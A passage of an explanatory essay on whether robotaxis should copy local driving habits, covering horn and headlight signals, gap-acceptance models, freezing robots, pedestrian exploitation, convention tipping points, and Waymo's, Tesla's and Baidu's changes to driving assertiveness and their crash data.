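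Sending a signal offers no such protection. The other driver decides what the taxi's flash meant, and she may be a tourist, a novice or one of the 9%. If she reads it as an invitation, she may drive into the path of a motorcyclist she can't see. The taxi's sensors cover every direction at once and might detect him, which is the best argument for letting machines wave people through. But parked vans block sensors too, and the taxi doesn't need the signal, because it can give way by stopping and staying stopped.

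Some engineers would rather invent a new signal that means the same everywhere. *Rethinking External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles* (Tran, Dey and Tomitsch, 2026) reviews 620 publications on lights, displays and other external signals for automated vehicles. Researchers increasingly favour simple visual cues that make the car's intention clear, but they still disagree about whether the cars need special signals. The displays tend to do well in virtual-reality experiments, while trials with physical prototypes give more mixed results. Companies have put few of these ideas on the road. Waymo has tried a roof-dome display, and Mercedes-Benz has approval for turquoise lights that show when a car is driving itself, but most automated vehicles in China appear to run without dedicated signals. Pedestrians still rely mainly on seeing a vehicle slow, stop or edge forward.

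The case for sending warnings is stronger. One expert interviewed for *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* considered automated vehicles morally obliged to alert others visually when a hazard arises. Silence can also mislead where riders sound the horn before they pass, because someone who hears nothing may conclude that nobody is there. A silent car could therefore be more dangerous in Ho Chi Minh City than in Stockholm.

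### Noise for people who aren't driving

A horn meant to warn one driver also disturbs everyone else within earshot. It may disturb people less where they are used to horns. Phan, Yano and colleagues (2009) found some support for this in *Annoyance caused by road traffic noise with and without horn sounds*. They played 12 kinds of traffic noise, with and without horns, to listeners in Hanoi and in Kumamoto, Japan, using the same procedure in both cities. The Japanese listeners were more annoyed by traffic noise with horns than by noise without them, and horns affected the Vietnamese listeners less.

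Horns may still be harmful in Hanoi even when they don't annoy people, because people can get used to a sound that damages their hearing. *Horn Use Patterns and Acoustic Characteristics in Congested Urban Traffic* cites an earlier survey of Vietnam's two largest cities in which 93% of respondents found road traffic noise unpleasant.

The same researchers measured a motorcycle horn in an echo-free room. A single short press measured 87 decibels, and the more insistent patterns averaged 13 to 17 decibels more over a 1.5-second window. The exact increase is doubtful, because sounding a steady horn for three times as long adds only about 5 decibels to such an average. This horn must also have become louder after the first press, and other horns may not. Still, a machine that copied all the local horn patterns would make far more noise than one that used only the single press.

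India's laws against this kind of noise have had little effect. NPR's *India's honk-happy drivers are switching to even louder horns* (2025) reports that the police can fine drivers up to $25 for honking too much or without reason. Reporters counted 27 honks in one minute at a Mumbai junction in mid-afternoon. A senior traffic officer ranked honking between sixth and tenth among the force's priorities, and a constable said that some colleagues had lost hearing. A few years ago the roads minister, Nitin Gadkari, proposed horns that play Indian instruments such as the flute or violin, which would have changed the sound of the honking without making it less frequent.

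Many Mumbai drivers believe that nobody will move unless they honk. Sumaira Abdulali, who founded a charity that campaigns against noise, replies that when everyone honks, nobody moves anyway. Shopkeepers report rising demand for louder horns because pedestrians ignore the standard ones. If Abdulali and the shopkeepers are both right, each driver gains a little by being louder than the rest, but only until the others catch up. Robotaxis that matched the local habit would add to this escalation and break the written law, which even a company that adapts to local norms has promised to obey.

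### How Google and Waymo taught a car to honk

Waymo's *Sounds of the self-driving car* (2016) describes how the company, then Google's self-driving project, tried to make its cars honk only when doing so made driving safer. The engineers taught the software to recognise situations such as another driver swerving into the car's lane or backing out of a blind driveway. It also had to distinguish a car making a three-point turn from one about to drive down the wrong side of the road. At first the horn played only inside the vehicle, and test drivers noted whether each beep was appropriate. Once the software had improved, the engineers connected it to the real horn.

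The design had two main sounds. The car might give two short, quiet pips as a friendly notice to a vehicle reversing slowly towards it, and it gave one long, loud honk for anything urgent. The stated aim was to honk "like a patient, seasoned driver", but seasoned drivers use the horn differently in different cities. In Ho Chi Minh City, drivers press the horn twice briefly to repeat a demand, so the two pips could come across as nagging.

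The trouble with honking in San Francisco came from a feature Waymo introduced in the summer of 2024, not from foreign habits. The feature sounded the horn when another car reversed too close at low speed. A spokesperson told Kothari (2024), in *Self-Driving Waymos Keep Honking At Each Other*, that it worked well in traffic, but that the company hadn't expected the situation to arise so often in its own parking lots. Dozens of empty taxis were gathering in a lot beside apartment buildings and manoeuvring around one another. heise online's *Honking in parking lots at night* describes chain reactions of honking that woke residents as late as 4 a.m.

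The honking began on 28 July and came back after at least two Waymo software updates, according to NewsNation's *Driverless Waymo cars still honking despite software fix*. Sophia Tung, a software engineer who lived nearby, was livestreaming the lot with relaxing music. Vishay Nihalani, Waymo's director of product and operations, went on the stream to apologise. He said there, according to Engadget's *Waymo director says the company's cars won't honk at each other anymore*, that the company had meant the feature for public roads and had never intended idling taxis to honk at each other.

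The rule failed because it applied regardless of who would hear the horn. Nihalani justified honking as a way to prevent collisions with distracted human drivers, but the other taxis had no human drivers. The warning was useless to them and disturbed the neighbours, who had no say in it. A fixed quiet period might not have solved the problem either. Rule 112 of the Highway Code, which Mock Theory Test reproduces, bans the horn in built-up areas between 11.30 pm and 7 am, but makes an exception when another road user poses a danger, so software that treats every reversing car as a danger would still honk during those hours.

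### Which signals a machine should send

A self-driving car should learn to read every signal that local drivers use, including the rude and illegal ones, and check each against how the other vehicle is moving. It should send far fewer signals itself. In every city, it should use turn signals, hazard lights when it is stopped in a dangerous place, and the horn when someone is about to cause a collision, all within local law. If slowing down would prevent the collision just as well, the car should slow down instead of honking.

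A self-driving car should not flash its headlights to mean "go ahead" anywhere, even where the habit is common, because people who misread the signal may be hurt and the car can yield without it. Honking in annoyance has no safety benefit. Thanking people is more debatable. The drivers studied by Ba and colleagues appreciated a honk after they had made way, and a machine that never acknowledges a favour may seem rude. But a thank-you beep is still noise, and flashing the hazard lights in thanks looks like a breakdown to anyone who doesn't know the custom.

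The difficult case is the single short honk used in Ho Chi Minh City to tell a rider that someone is behind. It has a plausible safety function, and a car that never used it might surprise people who listen for it. It seems right to allow the car one short, quiet honk where the law permits it and slowing down would not be enough. The company should first test whether riders are more likely to move into the path of a car that doesn't honk, because the interviews and sound measurements from Ho Chi Minh City can't establish this.

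## Does ignoring local merging habits make a car harder to predict?

A car also signals by moving or waiting. When a self-driving car waits at the end of a slip road and passes up a gap that any local driver would have taken, the people around it have to guess why. Wang and colleagues argue that drivers who follow informal norms are easier to predict. Dong, van Arem and Farah (2025), in *Toward developing socially compliant automated vehicles*, likewise define a socially compliant car as one that behaves predictably and meets the expectations of the people around it, including those of the local driving culture.

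A car can be predictable without driving like the locals. One that waits four seconds every time, in every city, surprises only people who expect it to follow local habits. So it matters how many people expect that, how long they keep expecting it, and what happens when they are wrong.

### How long a cautious car waits

Traffic engineers call the decision to enter a stream of traffic gap acceptance. Troutbeck and Brilon's *Unsignalized Intersection Theory* describes the usual model, in which all drivers at a junction share one critical gap, the shortest they will accept, and apply it every time. Real drivers are less uniform and consistent, but Troutbeck and Brilon put the resulting error at only a few percent. The critical gap is hard to measure because a roadside observer learns only that it lies between the longest gap a driver refused and the gap she took. In light traffic, she may take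 a ten-second gap simply because it came first, even if she would have accepted a shorter one.

W. F. Adams derived the earlier formula for a driver's average wait in random traffic, (e^(*qT*) − *qT* − 1) / *q*, in 1936 for pedestrians waiting to cross a road. Here *q* is the number of vehicles per second and *T* is the critical gap. A gap lasts at least *T* seconds with probability e^(−*qT*), so a driver refuses e^(*qT*) − 1 gaps on average before accepting one. Multiplying that number by the average length of a refused gap gives the average wait.

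At 1,200 vehicles an hour, one vehicle passes every three seconds on average. A driver who needs a four-second gap refuses about 2.8 gaps of about 1.6 seconds each, and so waits about 4.4 seconds. A driver who accepts a 1.5-second gap waits only 0.4 seconds.

If traffic were random, many cars would be half a second apart, but drivers in a single lane seldom follow that closely. Cowan (1984), in *Adams' formula revised*, used a more realistic model in which cars travel in bunches, about two seconds apart, with longer gaps between bunches. The table applies both models to the same two drivers and assumes that bunches average three cars at 1,200 vehicles an hour.

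| Traffic on the main road | Average wait, driver who accepts 1.5 s | Average wait, driver who needs 4 s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,200 an hour, random | 0.4 s | 4.4 s |
| 1,200 an hour, bunched | 0.4 s | 10 s |
| 1,800 an hour, random | 0.7 s | 8.8 s |
| 1,800 an hour, bunched | 0.6 s | no limit |

At 1,800 vehicles an hour, cars two seconds apart fill the lane, so a driver who needs a four-second gap never gets in. The assertive driver's results barely differ between the models, because she can enter in the middle of a bunch. But she can do that only if the driver behind her brakes, which neither model includes. Both assume that drivers on the main road never react to a waiting car. In a city where drivers slow down for waiting cars, the cautious car would do better than it does in the table.

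### The driver behind

A waiting car is easy for drivers on the main road to predict because it stays still, but it is harder to predict for the driver queuing behind it. She may wrongly expect it to go each time it refuses a gap that a local driver would have taken. In random traffic, this happens e^(*q*(*T*₂ − *T*₁)) − 1 times per merge on average, where *q* is the traffic flow on the main road and *T*₁ and *T*₂ are the critical gaps (the shortest gaps accepted) of local drivers and the car. If these are 1.5 and four seconds, the average is 1.3 refused gaps at 1,200 vehicles an hour and 2.5 at 1,800. In bunched traffic, it is more than four even at 1,200.

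Suppose she has stopped two metres behind the car and is looking over her shoulder at the traffic. She sees a gap of 2.5 seconds, assumes the car has gone, and pulls away at 1.5 metres per second squared. She hits it 1.6 seconds later at about 9 km/h. If the car had crept forward before it stopped, she would have had even more reason to think it was going.

Human drivers also surprise one another by waiting when the driver behind expects them to go. In *Rear end crashes*, Baldock, Long and colleagues (2005) describe a crash in Adelaide in which a driver waiting to turn left stayed put, and the driver behind responded to a gap in the traffic and ran into her. The researchers thought a simpler junction might have prevented the crash, but they named the striking driver's inattention as the main cause. Injuries in rear-end crashes tended to be minor. People in the struck car were more likely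 to need hospital treatment than those in the car that hit it, so a robotaxi's passengers would bear most of the harm from its unexpected caution.

Drivers often hit automated cars from behind. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characteristics Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Pre-crash Scenarios*, classified 322 crashes in California between 2018 and January 2024 in which the car was driving itself. In 105 of them, a vehicle ran into another that had stopped ahead, and the automated cars were damaged mostly at the rear. One cluster, in which cars were giving way on a ramp outside peak hours before joining the main road, closely fits the idea that ignoring local merging habits makes a car harder to predict. But the cluster was small, and Li and colleagues noticed tall greenery blocking the view at most of the ramp sites. In the largest cluster, the car had stopped at traffic lights, where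 merging habits play no part.

These crash counts also don't account for mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) explains that if automated cars have far fewer crashes of other kinds, rear-end crashes will make up a larger share of the total even if they are no more frequent per mile. The same paper cites a comparison covering 7.1 million miles in which Waymo's driverless cars had 80% fewer injury crashes per mile than a human benchmark. The danger to the driver behind is plausible, and engineers should design for it, but the crash records don't show that unfamiliar merging habits cause many crashes.

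### When caution stops the car altogether

Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described a more extreme failure, the "freezing robot problem", in 2010. According to Trautman's *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (2013), once the surroundings become complex enough, the robot's path-planning software classifies every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless manoeuvres.

Part of the cause is uncertainty about where each person will be over the next few seconds. The further ahead the robot predicts, the larger the area each person might occupy, and in a crowd these areas soon cover the whole floor. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) repeats an argument from Trautman's work that even perfect prediction of each person would not be enough. People in a crowd make room for one another, but a robot that plans as if nobody will make room for it cannot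 count on a gap that opens only when it starts to move. The same thing can happen on a slip road. If drivers slow down only for a car that is already edging in, a car that waits for a four-second gap may be unable to merge until rush hour ends.

Trautman, Ma and colleagues, in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, tested a remedy in a university cafeteria. Their software predicted the paths of the robot and the people jointly. It started with a separate prediction for each, lowered the probability of any combination of paths that brought two of them too close together, and steered the robot along its path in the most probable combination. Over about three months, the robot completed 488 six-metre runs through lunchtime crowds, each controlled by this software, one of several alternatives, or a person operating it remotely.

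The cooperative software did about as well as the human operators in crowds of nearly one person per square metre. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often, and a simpler one that only reacted to nearby obstacles failed above 0.55 people per square metre. An operator stayed within a few metres of the robot throughout, which probably made people more careful around it under every method. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) adds that performance gets worse well before a robot stops completely, and counts a self-driving car's creeping across an intersection as a milder form of freezing.

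In the cafeteria results, the planner that assumed people would not cooperate was more dangerous than the one that assumed they would. This is evidence against the view that a uniform policy is safe because it is cautious, but it doesn't show that a car must copy local merging habits. A car could correctly predict that local drivers will slow down, use the room they leave, and still keep a minimum distance that its makers set by the same formula for every city.

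### When people learn that it will give way

The opposite risk is that people take advantage of a machine that always yields. In *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018), Millard-Ball analysed the encounter between a pedestrian and a self-driving car as a game of Chicken. Pedestrians usually give way to human drivers, even when they have priority, because they have more to lose and the driver may be drunk or distracted. A self-driving car that reliably stops removes that fear, so pedestrians can cross whenever it has room to brake. An earlier summary, *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), also applied the argument to encounters between self-driving cars, which could cut in front of one another, relying on the other to brake.

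*Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) uses Waymo's published recordings of real traffic to compare 706 occasions when a human driver cut in front of a Waymo car with 3,172 when one cut in front of another human driver nearby. Drivers left a median gap of 7.6 metres in front of the Waymo cars and 9.6 metres in front of the human drivers. The gap was still shorter for Waymo cars at similar speeds (7.5 metres against 9.3), so differences in speed don't fully explain the result.

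Alhuraish and colleagues offer two explanations. Drivers may be exploiting a car that they know won't resist, or they may have judged, correctly, that it brakes smoothly and that a shorter gap in front of it is safe. The details fit the second explanation somewhat better. Only 9% of the gaps in front of Waymo cars were under five metres, compared with 14% in front of human drivers, and drivers exploiting the car would presumably have left more of these very short gaps. The researchers see the larger speed difference as a sign of exploitation, since the typical driver who cut in was travelling about 7 km/h faster than the Waymo car. But a faster car that moves in ahead is pulling away, which makes a short gap less dangerous.

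Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, tested a way to stop pedestrians from exploiting a car. Their small vehicle usually slowed down for pedestrians but always had some chance of continuing, so pedestrians could not be sure it would yield. It chose its speed from a game-theoretic model in which each side weighs seconds of delay against the harm of a collision or the discomfort of a close pass. Twenty-seven people each crossed its path 20 times. A passenger could cut the power at any time, and the vehicle never exceeded 0.2 metres per second.

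Pedestrians won 57% of the conflicts, but this is weak evidence of how willing people are to push in, because the experimenters moved the vehicle's starting point after each crossing to keep the contest close. The pedestrians behaved as if a collision were about as bad as losing three seconds, which makes sense only because the vehicle was so slow and had an emergency stop. The passenger had to use the stop in only three of the 540 crossings, and each time the pedestrian said afterwards that they had been deliberately testing the operator and would have been less aggressive without this protection.

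A real car should not threaten pedestrians with even a small risk of being hit, no matter how well this keeps traffic moving. Makers have gentler options on a slip road, where a car can show that it is going to merge by signalling early and matching the speed of the traffic.

### Can people learn to expect a uniform car?

Defenders of a uniform policy can reply that the surprise is temporary. A driver who knows that robotaxis wait for four seconds will not run into one while it waits. This works only if people can recognise a self-driving car and have learned how it behaves.

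The evidence that people treat automated cars differently is mixed. *Wait or cross?* (2026) summarises a survey of 493 Australians, who said they would be more willing to cross in front of an automated vehicle than a human-driven one in risky situations. But *Human-Centered Design for Connected Automation* (2025) describes research in which pedestrians expected fully automated vehicles always to stop for them, yet observation on real roads found no discernible difference in how they behaved around them. Stated intentions are a poor guide here, as they were with crossing on red. The Waymo recordings are better evidence because they show actual driving, but they don't prove that drivers recognise automated cars, since a driver can see in her mirror that the car behind is leaving plenty of room without realising that nobody is at the wheel.

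Drivers need repeated encounters with robotaxis to learn how they merge, and a small fleet provides few. If one vehicle in 500 is a robotaxi, a driver who queues behind another vehicle at a merge twice a day will be behind a robotaxi about once every eight months. People who live in a district full of robotaxis will learn much faster, but visitors may never learn. What people have learned also goes out of date when a company changes its cars' driving style, as Waymo has.

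External markings such as Mercedes-Benz's turquoise lights could help drivers recognise a self-driving car, but they don't show which gaps it will accept. If three companies choose three different critical gaps, a driver who recognises a self-driving car still won't know what it will do. Self-driving cars may also fail to predict each other. *First Robotaxi Triell* (Herger, 2026) reports a filmed stand-off between a Zoox, a Waymo and a Tesla Cybercab, although one video is only an anecdote. A marking would be much more useful if every car that carried it merged in the same way, which would require an agreement between competitors or a rule from a regulator.

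Markings that identify a car as self-driving also make it easier to exploit. The Drive's *Pedestrians could bully self driving cars into traffic jam hell* reports Millard-Ball's caveat that people can take advantage of self-driving cars only if they can recognise them. If they can't, a pedestrian has to assume that an approaching car may have a careless human driver. A uniform car that everyone recognises is therefore easier to predict but also easier to take advantage of.

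### When the fleet is large enough to change the habit

A large fleet of self-driving cars could change the local habit, which this section has so far treated as fixed, because other people learn from the traffic around them. Suppose a city's drivers can follow either of two conventions. Under *yielding*, merging drivers wait for a long gap and drivers in the lane keep their speed. Under *pushing in*, merging drivers take short gaps and drivers in the lane brake to make room. The numbers below are invented, and each is a driver's gain from one encounter.

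| | Other driver follows yielding | Other driver follows pushing in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| You follow yielding | 3 | 0 |
| You follow pushing in | 0 | 2 |

If a share *p* of road users yield, a driver who yields scores 3*p* on average and one who pushes in scores 2(1 − *p*). The two scores are equal when *p* is 0.4. Below that, each driver does better by pushing in, even though everyone would be better off if all yielded.

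A small fleet can't change a local habit of pushing in. If 5% of the traffic consists of robotaxis that always yield and all the human drivers push in, a driver who yields earns 0.15 per encounter and one who pushes in earns 1.9. The human drivers have no reason to change, so the fleet has to adopt the local habit or put up with the mismatch. The tipping point comes when 40% of the traffic yields, but the fleet may not need to be that large. If 30% of the human drivers already yield, a fleet that always yields needs to make up only about 15% of the traffic.

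The table assumes that a driver gains nothing by pushing in on someone who yields. Any gain raises the tipping point. If she gains 1, yielding becomes the better choice only when half of road users yield, and if she gains 2, only when two thirds do. If she gains 3 or more, yielding is never the better choice, however many robotaxis yield. Whether a large fleet could make a city's drivers more patient therefore depends on how much they gain by pushing in on its cars.

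In 2018, Damon Centola and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on tipping points in conventions. They paid people in online groups to agree with a series of partners on a name for a face. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers added confederates who always used a different one. The group switched to the confederates' name only when confederates made up about a quarter of the group or more. The two names were equally good, so the threshold in the simple game above would be half. A smaller share was enough in the experiment because people chose names based on what their last several partners had used. Meeting a few confederates in a row could convert someone, who then helped convert others.

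Robotaxis might benefit from the same effect where they cluster in a few districts. But the 25% figure shouldn't be applied to traffic. Nobody in the experiment could gain by exploiting the confederates, and a mismatch cost only a few cents, while one in traffic can damage a car. The participants also couldn't tell who the confederates were. Drivers who recognise robotaxis can learn one habit for them and keep another for everyone else. Even a large fleet might then not change how humans treat one another.

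Traffic simulations of mixed fleets are of limited help with this question. Alhuraish and colleagues point out that the standard simulators use gap-acceptance figures from studies of human drivers among other human drivers. A simulation based on those figures can estimate how much delay a fleet of cautious cars would cause if people kept driving as before, but it can't show whether people would change how they drive.

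Experiments with people in driving simulators avoid that assumption. In *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026), 63 people drove past motorway ramps with varying shares of automated trucks around them. They had about four near or actual rear-end collisions per 100 km, regardless of the share of automated trucks. This is only weak evidence against a tipping point, because the vehicle ahead was a truck in only 18% of these cases and habits may take longer to change than one experiment lasts.

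An adaptive fleet would also shape local habits. Suppose a city's drivers are slowly becoming more patient, and 45% now yield. That is past the 40% tipping point in the game above, so without robotaxis the habit would keep spreading. A company that measured local behaviour would find that most drivers still push in, and would set its cars to do the same. Once those cars made up about 11% of traffic, the share of road users who yield would fall below 40%, and the city would go back to pushing in. The company's next measurements would then appear to confirm its original assessment of local habits.

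## What happened when companies changed how assertively their cars drive?

Waymo's fleet in San Francisco is the closest thing to a real test of these arguments. Residents had years to get used to its robotaxis driving very cautiously before the company made them more assertive in 2025. Tesla and Baidu are smaller cases. Tesla programmed its cars to roll through stop signs, as many Americans do, and people in Wuhan complained that Baidu's cars were too timid.

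### Waymo becomes "confidently assertive"

Waymo described its cars as adaptable long before 2025. In the 2021 post about San Francisco's hills, Waymo wrote that drivers waiting to turn stop in different places at different intersections, and that its car observes them and adjusts its own starting position. In a 2023 post, Waymo explained how it prepares for regions with a different driving culture. Specialists first drive the cars manually, then note local peculiarities while the cars drive themselves. Engineers also use a virtual replica of the place to measure how well the software copes. Neither post mentions a local habit that Waymo had decided not to copy.

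Despite these changes, the cars remained noticeably more polite than San Francisco's drivers. Bindley's Wall Street Journal report, *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025), describes a passenger who spent several minutes stuck behind a double-parked car because her Waymo wouldn't go around it. In an NPR interview (WUKY, *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?*), Bindley recalled that when a Waymo and a human driver reached a four-way stop together, the Waymo always let the human go first.

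By June 2025, Waymo's cars had begun to drive more assertively. SFist, citing a San Francisco Chronicle report, described Waymos that started rolling at a crosswalk when a pedestrian had nearly finished crossing, which most human drivers also do, although it is technically against the rules. William Riggs, a University of San Francisco professor who had been documenting the cars' behaviour, saw much more anticipation and assertiveness in general.

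Waymo's managers gave two reasons for the change. According to Highways News' *Driverless taxis “beginning to react like humans” in San Francisco*, David Margines, a director of product management, had expected a trade-off between obeying every traffic law and getting passengers to their destinations in reasonable time, but concluded that there wasn't one because an assertive driver is more predictable. Chris Ludwick, a senior director, told Bindley that cars disrupt traffic when they are too passive, and that "confidently assertive" driving was necessary to expand the service in such a busy city. Margines's reason concerns safety, while Ludwick's concerns traffic flow and Waymo's business, which a change could help without making the cars safer.

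Ludwick's example was a delivery truck that blocks the lane on a street with a double yellow line. A driver isn't supposed to cross the line but isn't supposed to obstruct traffic either. Humans go around the truck, and Waymos now do the same.

Going around the truck is sensible, but it is a weak example of following a local norm, because drivers in most cities would do the same and the car is choosing between two conflicting written rules. A company with a uniform policy could program this manoeuvre everywhere, provided the car waited until it could see that the oncoming lane was clear.

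It is also unclear how local the change was. Neither Ludwick nor Margines said whether the cars in Phoenix, which run on the same system, became more assertive too. If they did, Waymo replaced one uniform style with another, and people in quieter cities may have received a driving style designed for busier traffic. If only the San Francisco cars changed, Waymo's policy was closer to an adaptive one.

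### What people on the street noticed

Marc Schreiber was crossing a San Francisco street in front of a Waymo, and the car started to accelerate as soon as he had passed the front of it. He told Bindley that this caught him off guard. He guessed, correctly, that the company had made its cars more aggressive.

A human driver might well have done the same, so Margines could say that the car was behaving as pedestrians should expect. But Schreiber had learned to expect Waymos to drive differently. The change may have made the cars easier to predict for drivers who treat them like any other vehicle, but it made them harder to predict for people used to the old style.

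The change also helped some people and disadvantaged others. The passenger who had been stuck behind the double-parked car now takes Waymos downtown without hesitation, and drivers behind the Waymos presumably wait less, but pedestrians get less room. Nobody has published a survey of either group, so the evidence is limited to a few people's experiences.

Other reports are harder to classify. Witnesses told Bindley about two Waymos that changed lanes together in a tunnel and one that didn't stop completely at a stop sign. Waymo says its cars are designed to come to a full stop. Bindley also describes a Waymo that changed lanes without signalling. A missing signal makes a car harder to predict in any city, so this can't have been a deliberate attempt to be predictable.

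The best-documented incident happened in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, in September 2025. Police officers looking for drunk drivers saw a Waymo make a U-turn past a sign that forbade it. They pulled the car over but couldn't write a ticket because it had no driver, a gap in the law that California has since moved to close. Newsday (2025) reports that the officers called the turn a "glitch" and told the company about it. They may have been right, but the published accounts don't show whether the car missed the sign or gave it too little weight, and only the second would be a fault of assertive driving. Bindley told NPR that Waymo had said it did not intend to make its cars bend the rules.

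Pedestrians were also complaining before the change. Ionescu (2024), in *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians*, summarises a column by Geoffrey Fowler of the Washington Post, who recorded Waymos driving past more than a dozen times as he tried to use a marked crosswalk near his home. According to Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop for Pedestrians in Crosswalks*, Waymo would not admit to breaking any law but acknowledged room for improvement. Some of Fowler's friends found the cars too careful on quiet streets, and others found them too aggressive around schools. Both complaints could be fair, because a car can be too timid at a four-way stop and too pushy at a crosswalk. Changing a single assertiveness setting would then fix one problem by making the other worse.

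### Did the change make the cars less safe?

Waymo's latest crash comparison covers 271.3 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas up to June 2026. Waymo's cars had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. They also had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death and 93% fewer in which a pedestrian was hurt.

The human figures come from police crash records and mileage estimates for the same counties. Waymo's researchers count only passenger vehicles on surface streets and give more weight to the areas where the robotaxis drive most. They also raise the human injury rate because an estimated 32% of injury crashes go unreported. The benchmark is therefore the average driver, including drunk and distracted ones, which is easier to beat than the careful local driver whose habits a company might want its cars to copy.

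These totals combine the polite years with the assertive ones, so they can't be used to isolate the effect of the change in style. Waymo says it pools its software releases because splitting the miles would make the statistics less reliable. In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, warns that the software keeps changing, so today's cars may differ from those that drove many of the recorded miles.

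A rough comparison is still possible by subtracting Waymo's figures up to December 2025 from its latest ones. This leaves the first half of 2026, when the more assertive style was already in use. The table shows the results for injury crashes in the San Francisco area.

| | Up to December 2025 | January to June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Driverless miles | 53.5 million | 28.9 million |
| Injury crashes | 41 | 14 |
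| Injury crashes per million miles | 0.77 | 0.48 |
| Human benchmark per million miles | 7.47 | 5.30 |
| Waymo compared with benchmark | 90% fewer | 91% fewer |

Compared with human drivers, Waymo's cars did about as well after they began driving more assertively as they had before. Their crash rate fell by more than a third, but the human benchmark for the same miles fell by almost as much, probably because Waymo had expanded into areas where everyone crashes less.

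There were too few crashes to settle the matter. After allowing for the easier roads, the result is compatible with anything from a halving of the risk to a rise of about 60%. The first column also includes some driving from after the change. The fleet's total mileage rose from 127 million in September 2025 to 170 million in December, so about a quarter of the miles up to the end of that year came after the change was well under way. Waymo may also have revised its methods between the two releases. The more assertive cars in San Francisco still had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but we can't tell from these figures whether they would have had even fewer without the change.

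The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) provides an independent baseline for 2021 to 2024, before the change. It counts only crashes that a person would typically report to the police, including those that only damaged property. Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer of these crashes per mile than human drivers overall, but only 35% fewer in San Francisco, so that city had more room for improvement than the injury figures suggest. Repeating the study for 2025 and 2026 with the same method would come much closer to a proper before-and-after test.

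### Who hits whom

If passive driving surprises the driver behind, as in the merging example, a cautious fleet should get hit from behind unusually often. Waymo counts 88 front-to-rear crashes with an injury up to June 2026, 48% fewer than the 169 expected from human drivers over the same distance. The reduction at intersections was much larger, at 96%.

A car that almost never rear-ends others but is rear-ended as often as other cars would show a reduction of about half. The benchmark counts both the striking and the struck vehicle in each ordinary rear-end crash, so about 85 of its 169 would be struck vehicles, close to Waymo's 88. So the robotaxis' caution doesn't seem to have caused a large excess of rear-end injuries, but their quick reactions haven't protected them from being hit from behind either.

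The same subtraction gives 57 such crashes up to December 2025, compared with about 51 expected, and 31 since then, compared with about 34 expected. Margines would predict a shift in this direction, but chance could easily produce one this large, and the newer figures include Atlanta for the first time.

Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviews Waymo's reports on 78 crashes after the change, between August 2025 and March 2026, that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Half of those Waymos had stopped at a sign or light, where other drivers should have expected them to stop. Only six of the 48 were yielding to a pedestrian or another vehicle, the situation in which local habits about who goes first would matter most.

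The same review found that when a Waymo made a mistake, it was almost always too cautious. In October 2025, one took a freeway entrance that it wasn't qualified to use and stopped in the right-hand lane just past the ramp for more than two minutes. An SUV trying to get around it then hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. The crash supports Ludwick's claim that passive cars can be disruptive, but a routing error caused the stop, and more assertive merging would not have prevented it.

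Waymo's comparison counts only crashes in which the robotaxi itself makes contact, so it would leave out that crash, in which nothing hit the Waymo, even if it had happened on a surface street. This rule is reasonable for matching police records, but it misses some of the harm that either driving style might cause. For example, two vehicles may collide while trying to pass a timid car, or a driver may swerve away from a pushy one and hit another vehicle. The comparison also leaves out near misses. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that found close calls between Waymos and both pedestrians and cyclists. To learn whether assertive driving causes more of them, researchers would need to know when each software version reached the road and how often people nearby had to brake or step back, much of which Waymo's cars already record.

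### Tesla's rolling stops and Baidu's slow taxis

Tesla went further than Waymo and programmed cars to commit a clear traffic violation. In 2020 it gave testers of its Full Self-Driving software, which requires human supervision, a feature that let the car roll through all-way stops at up to 5.6 mph. According to the recall report Tesla filed in 2022 with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, the car could do this only if the driver had enabled the feature, the car had a clear view and detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby, and every road into the junction had a limit of 30 mph or less.

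The feature copied a common American habit within set limits. After meeting the regulator, Tesla agreed to remove it and recalled nearly 54,000 cars with a software update. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries caused by the feature. The regulator seems right not to have waited for any, because the limits all depended on what the car could detect. If the car failed to detect a pedestrian, it would register every condition as met and roll through.

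In October 2025 Tesla introduced a driving profile called "Mad Max", which drives faster and changes lanes more often than its other profiles. Drivers soon posted videos of cars exceeding the speed limit. NHTSA said it was seeking information from Tesla and that the person behind the wheel remained responsible for obeying traffic law. Earlier that month, the agency had opened a wider investigation into Teslas that broke traffic laws while using Tesla's driving software.

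The regulator's answer about responsibility can't apply to a robotaxi with nobody at the wheel. The profile also has little to do with local norms, because the owner chooses it. Two identical Teslas on the same street may merge differently, and the drivers around them can't see which profile is on. Letting owners choose makes cars less predictable than either copying local drivers or driving the same way everywhere would.

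In Wuhan, residents had the opposite complaint. As Baidu's robotaxi service, Apollo Go, expanded there in 2024, they said its cars drove too slowly, stopped without warning and held up traffic. Public data doesn't show whether Baidu has since made its cars more assertive or, if it did, how that affected safety. The Chinese government doesn't publish crash data for robotaxis, according to Understanding AI, and the Berkeley researcher Steven Shladover says that censors remove the public's posts about crashes. In April 2026 Apollo Go's cars suddenly stopped across the city, some of them on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed. The cause looks like a failure of the whole service rather than excessive caution.

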